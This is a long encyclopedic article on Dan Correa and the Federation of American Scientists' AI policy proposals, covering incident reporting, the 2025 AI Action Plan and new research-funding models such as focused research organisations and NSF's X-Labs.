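# Dan Correa and the Federation of American Scientists' AI policy proposals

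## Correa, the Day One Project and the first AI proposals, 2019 to 2024

Dan Correa is chief executive of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonpartisan, nonprofit policy organisation in Washington. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, founded it in 1945. Since Correa joined in 2019, FAS has published a growing number of proposals on how the US government should test, buy, fund and govern artificial intelligence. Most are policy memos, short papers that name a problem, an agency that should act and the steps it should take. Outside experts write many of them, so their ideas are easily misattributed to Correa or FAS.

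Correa worked in innovation policy before he worked on AI. He was the first employee of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, according to FAS's profile *Daniel Correa*, and later spent four years at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. FAS gives his title there as Assistant Director for Innovation Policy. FUSE Corps, which places professionals in government, lists him as an executive fellow at OSTP in 2014 and 2015, his first job in government. In 2017 he set up the Federal Innovation Council, a forum for senior officials, at the Partnership for Public Service. He also ran a project at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute in which technical experts developed policy proposals. In 2019 he joined FAS to start the Day One Project, which took much the same approach.

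When FAS's president, Ali Nouri, left for the Biden administration in January 2021, Correa became acting president. The trustees made him chief executive later that year, citing his record with Day One in *FAS Announces Selection of Daniel Correa to Serve as Chief Executive Officer*. He also sits on the board of the Institute for Progress, another policy group, according to its page *Dan Correa*.

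In a March 2022 interview, Luminary Labs' *Science, infrastructure, and American innovation*, Correa said the founders of FAS thought the policy questions of the nuclear age were too important for scientists not to take part. FAS became known for advocating openness about nuclear weapons, and as chief executive Correa has aimed to widen its remit to all of science policy. By 2022 he was listing climate, economic competitiveness, access to opportunity and high-skilled immigration alongside nonproliferation. He did not name AI as a priority in that interview or in his statement on taking the job.

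### How the Day One Project works

The project began as a plan to give the winner of the 2020 presidential election 100 science and technology proposals, ready for the first day in office. Correa told Luminary Labs that it rested on three hypotheses. The first was that ideas move faster when someone shapes them for a particular moment, such as a change of president. The second was that good ideas often come from unexpected places, so FAS would run a platform for other people's proposals rather than a think tank for its own. The third was that an official has to be able to act on a memo, so it should give more space to implementation than to the idea. Correa's intended reader was a staffer, "someone whose name will never be public", rather than a vice president.

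Anyone can submit an idea, either to a year-round open call or to a programme on one topic, which FAS calls an accelerator or a sprint. In its current guidance, *Turning big ideas into real-world impact*, FAS asks for a summary with any supporting research, the problem, the reason to act now, the decision-maker and the specific steps that person would take, and what becomes possible if the idea works. Accepted authors then work with FAS staff, usually for a few hours a week over four to twelve weeks. An earlier version, *Democratizing the policymaking process*, limited memos to three pages and under 1,000 words, but FAS allowed up to about 3,000 words for its 2024 memos on AI legislation. FAS does not ask for a cost estimate in either version, and some memos have none.

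By March 2024 FAS had run 18 accelerators with 183 participants, who produced 132 memos and recommendations beyond the first batch, according to Correa's *Renewing the Call for Bold Policy Ideas* (2024). FAS says the Day One Project "inspired" more than $2.6 billion in federal investment. Correa's leading example is ARPA-H, a health research agency that Mike Stebbins and Geoff Ling argued for in a Day One memo. The agency had received over $2.5 billion. If the two figures count the same money, ARPA-H accounts for nearly all of the total. New agencies tend to have many advocates, so it is hard to tell how much the memo contributed to ARPA-H's creation.

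### An example: the AI incident hub

In June 2024 a team from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI advocacy group, used the format to propose a national system for reporting AI failures. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) open *Message Incoming* by asking whether an AI lab that found a dangerous new capability in its model would tell the world, tell the government in confidence, or quietly fix the problem before release.

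They argue that the government has no adequate way to learn about AI incidents. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, both keep databases of incidents, but they draw mainly on press reports and so probably catch a small fraction of cases. They propose that Congress create a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub, most likely at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards. They think companies would trust NIST more easily because it has no enforcement powers, and they compare it to NASA, which runs a confidential reporting system for the aviation regulator as a neutral third party.

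The hub would accept reports of both hazards and harm already done, as the OECD defines them. Its forms would allow a lot of detail but require very little, so that companies could report without fear of leaking secrets. Contributors could choose to reveal their identity only to hub staff. Those who let the hub share a redacted version of their report with other contributors would get fuller or earlier access to its data. Employees who reported a credible threat would have legal protection against retaliation, modeled on a California bill, SB 1047.

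The paper's cost estimate is $10–25 million a year. According to a footnote, the lower bound is based on the start-up funding of NIST's AI Safety Institute, and the upper bound on a mandatory cyber-incident programme that received $73.9 million in 2024. The paper does not explain how it got from $73.9 million to $25 million, but a voluntary scheme would presumably cost less because it has no rules to write.

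One of the frequently asked questions at the end of the memo is why a company would report on itself if it didn't have to, which is the plan's weak point. Croxton and colleagues answer that disclosure builds public trust and earns favour with enforcement agencies, and that confidentiality lowers the risk. But in the previous answer, they allow hub staff to share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, with "steps" to minimise retribution that they do not specify. A company's lawyers would want those steps in the statute before anyone filed a report.

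Eighteen months later, Congress had not built the hub. In December 2025 another nonprofit, the Future Society, was still calling for a national database, and Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) named FAS among the idea's supporters.

FAS supports an AI incident database, but the ARI plan is not FAS's own. In July 2023, almost a year before the memo, FAS asked the White House for a database run by the Department of Homeland Security, as Virtualization Review reported in *Scientists Seek Government Database to Track Harm from Rising 'AI Incidents'* (2023). The ARI team chose NIST to run it. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, proposes a related system that would take reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass them to the people who defend against them. It would be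 run by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. FAS published this memo too, though all three writers work for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

Each text must therefore be attributed to whoever's name is on it. A memo's plan belongs to its authors. Letters, press releases and formal comments to government state the position of FAS as an organisation, and Correa is responsible for what he signs or says. FAS selects ideas, coaches authors and helps them find an audience in government, but that doesn't mean it endorses every detail.

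### Correa, FAS and the 2023 executive order

FAS was making AI proposals in its own name by 2023. *118th Congress*, its list for the Congress that took office that January, included a standard process for vetting AI systems the government buys, money for NIST to build AI test beds, and American leadership on a global AI treaty like the Geneva Conventions and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

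President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and Correa welcomed it the same day. In FAS's *'Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI' is Necessary and Urgent* (2023), he called the order a significant step in the right direction. He recalled that scientists had founded the organisation in 1945 because they understood what atomic energy would mean, but added, "we don't think AI represents that kind of existential threat". He described AI as a fast-moving technology with massive implications for society and said it needed the public's attention now, above all in government services.

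Biden's order, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), went well beyond government services. It gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for safe AI development and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. It gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports to the government from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control. The reports had to cover the companies' training plans, their protection of model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) against theft, and their red-team results.

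Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

FAS's summary of the key provisions left out these duties on developers. It listed the federal AI workforce, foreign talent, red-teaming before government use and identity checks on cloud customers. Divyansh Kaushik, then an associate director at FAS, focused on visas. This emphasis is consistent with FAS having come to AI from innovation policy, and with Correa's remark about existential threats.

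Other writers FAS published took a darker view. Croxton and colleagues wrote of "possibly existential" harms from AI. Correa's emphasis shifted somewhat in September 2024, when FAS accepted $1.5 million from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit known for its 2023 call to pause advanced AI development, to study how AI affects nuclear, biological and other global risks. In *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024), he mentioned the inventors of the atomic bomb again, but neither repeated nor withdrew his earlier disclaimer.

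After the order, the government also set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI systems (NIST, 2024). FAS spent much of 2024 supporting it. In February it joined the institute's consortium of over 200 organisations, and Correa, in *FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium* (2024), called rigorous analysis of AI's impacts essential for public trust. In April FAS was one of five groups that led a letter asking Congress to meet a $48 million NIST request. "To pinch pennies now would be a shortsighted mistake," Correa said in the FAS (2024) announcement. More than 80 organisations signed the letter, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the American Civil Liberties Union.

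In July, FAS (2024), ARI and an industry association sent a letter asking the Senate to establish the institute in law. The institute rested on a president's order, which the next president could revoke.

### The 2024 election and the memos that followed

Correa's *Renewing the Call for Bold Policy Ideas* came out on March 21, 2024, and asked for proposals that either winner of the November election could use. He cited two early memos as proof that the method worked: the ARPA-H memo and a 2020 proposal for focused research organisations, a new kind of scientific team. He named four priority areas: government capacity; emerging technologies and global risk; innovation and competitiveness; and energy and environment. AI fell under the second, along with nuclear conflict, biological risks and threats to the planet. Correa singled out one AI memo for praise, a proposal for a centre to address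 disparities in maternal health.

FAS already had a separate call open for AI legislation proposals, which closed eight days later. Congress had considered many AI frameworks but passed none, and FAS wanted bipartisan proposals that lawmakers could take up. *Share Your Ideas for AI Legislation* invited teachers, labour organisers and journalists to contribute, as well as researchers and lawyers. FAS offered a staff mentor, help with pitching to congressional offices and $1,500 for each accepted proposal, but warned that it could not guarantee results.

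It produced fifteen memos, FAS's first large batch on AI, which are listed in *New Legislative Proposals to Deploy Artificial Intelligence Strategically* (2024). Few address risks from the most capable models. Six are about schools, on topics such as AI training for teachers and the effect of monitoring software on students with disabilities. Four are about research and business, including legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems in good faith and a visa for founders of AI companies with defence uses. Two are about health care. The other three fall under trust and safety: the incident hub, the early warning system and an update to children's privacy law.

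Alex Srdanovic wrote one of the fifteen proposals, *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate*. A colleague's article in Tech Policy Press, *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation to Support Its Role*, identifies Srdanovic as FAS staff. Srdanovic proposed that Congress charter a charity to raise private money for NIST, modelled on the CDC Foundation, which has raised $2.2 billion for public health programmes since 1995. Srdanovic points out that NIST gets about $1–1.3 billion a year, has received less than it asked for since fiscal year 2022, and struggles to match private pay.

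Srdanovic addresses the objection that donors may steer the work, citing Coca-Cola's gifts to the CDC Foundation for research on obesity and diet. The proposed safeguards would bar anonymous gifts and give donors no say over projects. They may not be enough for AI standards work, because the companies with the most money to give make the products NIST would be measuring, and they could influence its agenda by choosing when to give.

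FAS published more AI memos around the change of administration, on child safety and ways to authenticate digital content in January 2025 and on data sharing across government in March. It also started a fellowship on AI safety policy in January. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, his first day back in office, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House 2025). Days later he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an AI action plan, in an order that the Federal Register (2025) published on January 31.

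The AI Safety Institute continued after the order ended, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST (2025), CAISI stays within the agency and is industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI systems.

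## What FAS asked of the AI Action Plan, and what the plan contained, 2025

President Trump's January 2025 order called for an AI action plan but left its contents open. OSTP therefore published a Federal Register notice on February 6 inviting companies, universities, state governments and anyone else interested to propose priority actions by March 15. FAS responded with *Securing American AI Leadership*, which made 22 recommendations.

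Sixteen of the 22 recommendations are short versions of existing policy memos, but FAS filed them in its own name. Several of the memos contained proposals for Congress, which FAS reworked for an administration that could act by executive order. The filing doesn't give a cost for any recommendation, though some of the memos do.

FAS also tailored its arguments to the new administration. It credited Trump's first administration with laying the foundations of American leadership in AI, and it defended safety measures mainly as a way to increase adoption, arguing that "without public trust, AI adoption will stall". The technology news site The Stack reported in *Improve privacy standards to fuel AI adoption, US scientists tell government* that the advice largely went against the administration's relaxed approach to regulation. The conflict was smaller than that suggests, because hardly any of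 the 22 proposals would have put a new legal duty on AI developers. Most would have given a task to a federal agency or set up a voluntary scheme for companies.

### The four aims

FAS grouped its recommendations under innovation, adoption, secure and trustworthy AI, and stronger government institutions. To support innovation, it wanted the Department of Energy to run "self-driving labs", where robots make and test new materials around the clock. It also wanted the government to fund large shared datasets in the life sciences, and it backed a visa for foreign founders of AI companies with defence uses.

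On adoption, FAS proposed a federal centre to help state and local governments buy and use AI, a team of AI specialists inside the health department, and a recruitment drive to produce 100,000 more teaching graduates a year. It also wanted standard measurements of AI's energy use, because forecasts of demand varied too widely for utilities to plan around. The eight recommendations on secure and trustworthy AI ranged from sharing health data safely to testing whether AI research tools could help someone make a biological weapon.

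For the fourth aim, FAS asked the administration to keep existing efforts, including NIST's AI Safety Institute, the inventory of government AI uses that Trump had started in his first term, and the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot that gives academics computing power and data. In a separate letter, FAS urged the White House budget office, OMB, to keep the inventory as detailed as it had become in 2024, when agencies listed more than 1,700 uses. The Department of Homeland Security alone reported 158, marked 29 of them as high-risk and documented how it was reducing the risks of 24.

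### Threats, incidents and researchers

The early warning system came from the memo by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee. AI companies already test their most advanced models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, help make biological or chemical weapons, or copy themselves and spread. These abilities can appear unexpectedly, during development or after release. Under FAS's version, a developer that found one could report it confidentially to a government clearinghouse. The White House could then direct the relevant agencies to form a working group with companies to try to limit the danger and use the same ability for defence. The memo proposed putting the clearinghouse in the Commerce Department's export control office, but FAS left the choice of agency open. FAS also did not say what the government should do if a developer reported a dangerous ability but still wanted to release the model.

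The incident hub would cover AI systems already in use. FAS kept ARI's voluntary, confidential design, with NIST as a possible host, and added no new reason for companies to report on themselves.

Outside researchers can find problems that companies miss or keep quiet about, but they risk legal action if they probe a company's model without permission. Makers of ordinary software often promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith, and the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge them. In 2024 more than 350 researchers signed a letter asking for the same protection, known as a safe harbour, for AI research.

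FAS suggested two steps that would not need a new law. OMB could require agencies to put safe-harbour terms in their contracts for generative AI, and the Justice Department could state that good-faith testing does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. The contract terms would apply only to companies that sell to the government. The Justice Department's statement would reassure researchers about prosecution, but a company could still sue them or close their accounts.

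### Data, purchasing and the NIST foundation

Federal agencies are among the largest customers of data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. In an earlier comment to OMB, FAS pointed out that agencies had no explicit guidance on using such data, and that immigration authorities had bought location data and used it to track people without warrants. FAS wanted to extend to data brokers the FedRAMP programme, which checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them. A broker would have to pass before an agency could acquire a large dataset from it. This would help keep out careless or compromised sellers, but would not settle whether agencies should be able to buy location data at all.

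FAS proposed an online guide for agencies buying AI, run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. The guide would contain current rules, resources and examples of good practice.

FAS also revived Srdanovic's proposal for a NIST foundation, which would combine private gifts with public funds. Only Congress can charter one, so FAS asked the administration to start with a study of what a foundation could do for NIST's work on AI. A similar study had helped the Department of Energy get its own foundation, and a bill to create one for NIST had bipartisan support in the previous Congress. The summary in FAS's filing leaves out Srdanovic's safeguards against donors steering the work.

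### Interpretability

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model produces its outputs. Developers train a model on data instead of writing its rules by hand, so even they often cannot explain a particular answer. FAS, which mostly used the word "explainability", made interpretability its first recommendation and compared the effort it wanted to the Human Genome Project.

The proposed national initiative would publish open models, datasets and tools for researchers. It would develop benchmarks to test how well people can explain a system's behaviour, and set "common tasks", shared problems on which research teams compete. It would build a repository of techniques, with notes on where each one works and fails, and study which kinds of explanation help users. FAS wanted the president to launch the initiative by executive order. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which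 funds high-risk military research, would lead the science, NIST would write the benchmarks, and the Department of Energy would supply computing power. DARPA had run a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, but FAS thought the growth of AI since then called for a more ambitious effort.

A fellow in FAS's AI safety programme developed the idea further in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. The memo refers to CAISI, a name that dates from June 2025, so it came after the March filing. Its proposals are the fellow's own. The fellow's main worry is timing. AI companies expected to need another five to ten years to understand their models reliably, while some experts expected AI with human-level general abilities as early as 2027. If both are right, the government will have to choose between using powerful systems that nobody understands and falling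 behind less cautious countries.

The fellow also describes nearer-term uses. A better understanding of how a model stores facts could let engineers correct outdated ones or remove memorised secrets without damaging the rest of the model. Current methods for both tend to worsen performance. Better understanding could also help developers block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Developers can now find these only by trial and error.

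To fund interpretability research, the fellow wanted the next federal AI research strategy to name it as a priority. OMB could then tell agencies to match their budgets to the strategy. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would ask Congress for funds, and the agencies would spend the money on grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments.

The memo's other two recommendations are not in FAS's filing. One is for research agreements between the government, AI companies and interpretability groups. Government experts, who know the most about security threats, would help attack AI systems meant for high-stakes work, and interpretability researchers would help fix the weaknesses those attacks revealed.

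The other would change how agencies buy AI for such work. When comparing bids, an agency would mark a system down if its inner workings were poorly understood, so a more interpretable system could win at a higher price. Purchasing officers would need a way to rank systems by interpretability. The fellow concedes that such a ranking is hard to define at present and that standard measures may be premature. Until researchers produce them, agencies could not apply the preference consistently.

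### What the plan contained

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. In its assessment that month, FAS welcomed the plan's support for interpretability, evaluation, scientific datasets and a procurement toolbox. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* reproduces the plan's text.

| FAS's request, March 2025 | Closest provision in the plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| National explainability initiative | DARPA programme on interpretability, with CAISI and NSF |
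| Early warning of dangerous capabilities | CAISI tests of frontier models for security risks; a centre for sharing threat information |
| Voluntary incident hub | Updates to the government's incident-response playbooks |
| Safe harbour for researchers | None, though academics would test AI systems at a "hackathon" |
| Vetting of data brokers | None |
| Online guide to buying AI | GSA procurement toolbox |
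| NIST foundation | None |
| Life science datasets | Data quality standards; a possible genome-sequencing programme on federal land |
| NAIRR as a full programme | Groundwork for a permanent NAIRR |
| Visa for AI founders | None |

The administration gave much the same reason as FAS for working on interpretability. It wrote in the plan, as quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), that experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes the behaviour of AI systems hard to predict. Its response was smaller than FAS had in mind. An analysis from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) described the steps as modest given the potential risks, and the partnership between DARPA, CAISI and NSF as lacking the urgency and scale the problem called for.

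Some of the other matches are weaker than they appear. FAS wanted a guide to help officials judge what they were buying, but the plan's toolbox is closer to a shared catalogue. According to Inside Government Contracts' *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (2025), it is meant to make AI use more uniform across government and let agencies choose among several models. The threat-sharing centre would pass security information among operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids, whereas FAS's early warning system was meant to collect reports from AI developers, ideally before they released a model.

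### The provisions FAS opposed

FAS objected to three parts of the plan. One would have agencies that award AI funding "consider a state's AI regulatory climate", as quoted in EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), and limit funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. The Senate had recently voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI regulation, and EPIC, a privacy group, saw the provision as a partial revival of that moratorium.

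The administration's reason was that AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and that states with burdensome rules would waste the money. It also said it did not want to interfere with prudent state laws. But the plan gives no way to tell a prudent law from a burdensome one, so a state legislature could not know in advance whether a bill would cost the state funding.

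FAS objected to using federal money to discourage state AI laws. Its March filing had not discussed preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, and dealt with states mainly as AI buyers that needed help. Clara Langevin, an AI policy specialist at FAS, argued in the Tech Policy Press article *AI Accountability Starts with Government Transparency* that states should act on transparency if Washington did not. The article is about how governments disclose their own use of AI and is not an FAS statement on preemption.

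The second disputed provision called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that helps organisations identify and reduce the risks of AI. The administration presented this as a way to protect free speech from government interference. That does little to explain why references to climate change should go, but elsewhere in the plan, in a passage that CNAS (2025) also reproduces, the administration rejects "radical climate dogma" as an obstacle to building data centres and power plants.

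The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) defended the change. FAS had asked for a federal centre that would turn the framework into advice for state and local governments, so any deletion from the framework would carry over into that advice.

FAS's third objection was to the requirement that AI bought by the government be free of "ideological bias", a term the plan does not define. The administration argued that AI increasingly shapes how Americans get information, so it should pursue "objective truth rather than social engineering agendas". An accompanying order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, was to write this requirement into purchasing rules, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. Without a definition, a company cannot test whether its model complies before bidding, and an official could reject a model for giving answers the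 official disliked.

### What the government has done since

The administration later went further on state laws than the plan had proposed. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. The administration has also proposed a national standard that would override some state AI laws but let states keep their powers over matters such as child protection, zoning and their own purchasing.

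The parts FAS welcomed have seen some progress. GSA launched USAi, a service where agencies can try out and compare AI tools for free before buying them, and planned to add the toolbox in January, according to *The American AI Action Plan*, a guide by the government technology supplier Carahsoft. CAISI is responsible for writing evaluation guidelines for agencies and has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing before release, according to a fellow's memo in FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Another fellow has proposed a much larger CAISI.

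Incident reporting progressed more slowly. In November 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) was still urging the government to involve AI companies in rewriting its response playbooks and to include them in the threat-sharing centre. NAIRR was still a pilot in January 2026, when the House Science Committee (2026) held a hearing on the plan.

### How much of this was FAS's doing

The overlap between FAS's list and the plan is weak evidence of influence. The White House received more than 10,000 comments, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). ExecutiveGov counts over 90 policy actions in the plan, and Curl's index lists between 125 and 150, depending on how one treats joint projects. A sensible list of 22 proposals would probably have matched some of these actions even if the White House had never read it.

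Other groups had made similar requests. The submission from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, also supported federal research on interpretability. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that the plan's support for scientific datasets and focused research organisations matched its own requests. According to the fellow's memo, the first Trump administration's 2019 research strategy and a national commission in 2021 had already called for more interpretability research.

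The threat-sharing centre is especially hard to credit to anyone. Staff of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wrote the early warning memo that FAS summarised, and IAPS (2025) also asked for better sharing of threat information in its own submission to the White House. In IAPS's published reactions to the plan, IAPS researcher Christopher Covino called its steps on this promising.

An official's account of how the plan was put together, or a distinctive detail carried over from FAS's filing, would be better evidence of FAS's influence. The plan does not include the NIST foundation, the vetting of data brokers or the safe-harbour terms in contracts, which would have been fairly easy to trace to FAS.

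## Research institutions and government capacity, 2020 to 2026

The AI Action Plan supported focused research organisations (FROs), an idea that had appeared in a Day One memo almost five years earlier. An FRO is an independent team that works for a limited time to build one research tool or dataset. Correa has promoted the idea since 2020, and in 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a programme of up to $1.5 billion that grew partly out of it.

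Correa thinks federal research institutions are out of date and need to learn to experiment, an argument he has made more fully in his own name than anything he has said about AI. *Science and Technology Must Deliver for the Public*, which he wrote in June 2026 with Christofer Nelson of the Association of Science and Technology Centers, describes a research system "largely built for last century's world". They write that researchers often spend more time complying with grant rules than doing research, and that there is no evidence that most of the newer rules improve results. But they also criticise one proposed reform, a White House budget office rule that research institutions see as a threat to their ability to work at all.

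FAS campaigned for an independent National Science Foundation in the 1940s, Correa recalled in his letter for FAS's 2025 annual report. He now thinks the agency can change again. In an August conversation, *Experimenting with Science and Structure in Government* (2026), he said a technological revolution "will upend lots of things, and does provide a window" for reform.

Very little of this argument is about AI risk, and almost all of it would hold even if AI posed no danger. The June essay mentions AI governance once, in a list with biotechnology, energy security and community health. Correa's July essay on the NSF programme does not discuss AI's dangers, and in August he treated new technology mainly as an opportunity to rebuild institutions.

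### How an FRO differs from a grant and a company

In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (2020), Rodriques and Marblestone argue that neither universities nor companies are well suited to building some scientific tools that require a large, tightly coordinated team. Universities struggle because academic careers depend on individual credit. Companies are good at teamwork but have little reason to build something that benefits everyone and won't make money soon.

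An FRO is organised like a startup, with a chief executive and full-time staff, but it answers to its funders instead of shareholders. It licenses its results or releases them publicly. Its funding pays for a whole organisation, whereas a typical research grant supports a project inside an existing university. According to the memo, an FRO costs $25–75 million over five to seven years, roughly ten times what a typical academic grant provides. Funders would judge it by whether it hit a specific target, such as making a measurement much cheaper. It would then close and hand its work to a company or a larger public programme, unless exceptional circumstances justified a renewal.

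Rodriques and Marblestone wanted the next administration to start four FROs a year for four years, at a total cost of about $1 billion. OSTP would oversee the programme, and a programme manager, rather than a committee of peer reviewers, could choose the teams, because committees tend to avoid ideas that divide experts. Congress would fund the programme as a whole, so each new FRO would not need its own approval.

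### What the first ten produced

Federal agencies did not take up the plan at first. In *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, Correa (2026) says they "weren't ready" until philanthropy had answered some basic questions about the model. Marblestone and colleagues founded the nonprofit Convergent Research to answer those questions. By December 2025 it had launched ten FROs, and more than 30 philanthropic organisations had funded FROs, Marblestone told Correa in FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*.

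Marblestone's list of results includes the largest map yet of how drugs interact with their targets in the body and a global atlas of where adding alkaline material to the ocean would remove the most carbon dioxide. It also includes a 27-fold improvement in the cost-performance of proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. Correa repeats these results in his July essay. They show that FROs can build useful things, but neither Correa nor Marblestone compares them with what ordinary grants would have achieved with the same money. Rodriques was more cautious, calling the model "still an experiment, or really many experiments".

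One of the ten, the Lean FRO, makes what Marblestone and Correa call software for mathematics. Convergent launched it in 2023, and it matches Rodriques's example of "a verifiable programming language for expressing mathematics". Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. This is especially useful for AI, because a model can produce a long proof that looks convincing but contains a mistake.

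In the FAS interview, Marblestone said that software built by FROs had underpinned a new industry in AI for mathematics and had helped startups worth over $1 billion emerge. Lean supports the case for FROs, but it began at Microsoft Research in 2013, and volunteers wrote much of Mathlib, its library of mathematics. The FRO added full-time engineering to a tool that already had users. In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025) argue that academic institutions generally don't provide this kind of engineering teamwork.

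### From FROs to X-Labs

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy group whose board includes Correa, broadened the idea. IFP's *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (2022), which came out of a programme it ran with the Day One Project, called for a portfolio of independent research organisations. In 2025 IFP's Caleb Watney proposed "X-Labs" in *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, part of the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook. These independent institutions would receive long-term, flexible block grants. Some would resemble FROs, some would be open-ended institutes, and others would set up and support new labs, as Convergent does.

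In a later paper, *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, IFP proposed 25 X-Labs and argued that many projects applying AI to science are too speculative, or need too much engineering, for traditional grants. An FAS paper, *Sustaining Scientific Collections in the Age of AI*, addresses another obstacle to AI for science, the quality of the data. It points out that scientists will increasingly use AI models to access the specimens and records in collections, so those models need to reflect the collections accurately. It also suggests that AI companies' interest in science could bring collections new revenue.

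NSF announced a pilot called Tech Labs in December 2025. FAS welcomed it in *Team Science needs Teamwork*, but worried that university researchers would be left out because their work in the labs might not count towards tenure. FAS suggested placing graduate students in the labs full-time while their tuition still went to the university, creating short-term posts for professors, and paying universities for the use of their equipment and space.

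In May 2026 NSF launched the programme as X-Labs, with up to $1.5 billion over ten years. It uses "other transaction" authority, which lets an agency write flexible agreements outside the usual grant rules. The programme's leaders say in Ruiz (2026), *A New Model for Science Funding*, that each selected team starts with a "phase zero" of about nine months, in which it must make some technical progress and work out what kind of organisation it should be. In Heterodox STEM's *The Institute for Progress and Science*, a researcher who went through the call for proposals reports that the lab must then become independent, with its own governance and a team of only full-time employees. NSF pays as the lab reaches agreed milestones.

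The first two topics were scientific instruments and components for quantum systems. In September NSF invited proposals on AI for physical systems and announced two more topics for later in the year, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics". None of the five topics is about AI safety.

The evidence of FAS's influence is stronger for X-Labs than for most of the AI Action Plan. Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, told Ruiz that he had followed the discussion since the early days of FROs. But IFP contributed at least as much to the design. In his July essay, Correa credits Watney's "sharp policy thinking" but does not mention his own seat on IFP's board. He also helped champion the original FRO proposal, so his defence of X-Labs should be read as an advocate's.

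### The objections to X-Labs

In an essay in *Science*, the MIT economist Pierre Azoulay doubted that government funding was the right way to expand independent labs. *The $1.5 Billion Fairy Tale* (Pacheco-Torgal, 2026) summarises what appears to be the same essay, without naming its author. According to this summary, grants are bureaucratic and conservative but leave scientists free to move and to think independently, while institutes with block funding can develop their own hierarchies and patronage.

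Correa replies that government has often expanded models that philanthropy tested first. In 2003 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen put $100 million into a brain institute whose atlas of the mouse brain later supported federal research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds outstanding scientists instead of particular projects, and Azoulay's own research found that this encouraged novel work. But HHMI investigators mostly stay at their universities, so the example is weak evidence that the government can create good new institutes.

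The FROs are a closer precedent, but much smaller. NSF planned to give perhaps half a dozen X-Labs as much as $300 million each over six years, according to *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* (Mervis, 2026). That is up to $50 million a year per lab, compared with the $5–15 million a year that Rodriques and Marblestone proposed for an FRO.

Correa's better reply is that X-Labs are a limited experiment. He says they are supposed to close when they reach their goals, some will fail, and they take up only about 2% of NSF's budget. R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund generational breakthrough* (2026) puts that budget at $8.75 billion. Averaged over ten years, the programme would cost $150 million a year, or 1.7% of the budget, so his figure is about right. The share would rise to nearly 4% if Congress accepted the 55% cut that the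 White House proposed for 2027. The White House also seems to want more than an experiment. On the day X-Labs launched, before any lab had produced anything, OSTP director Michael Kratsios urged all federal research agencies to "follow suit".

Universities' more immediate worry is that X-Labs will take money from their researchers. By early July, NSF had made 2,179 grants in the fiscal year, compared with an average of 5,865 by that point in 2021 to 2024, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU, 2026). Mervis reported that hundreds of basic science programmes had lost 20–30% or more of their budgets, although NSF's total budget had fallen by only 3%. Unnamed sources suspected that the agency was freeing up money for X-Labs. Van Deelen (2026), in *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by Up to 30%*, added that the year's budget contained no funding for X-Labs.

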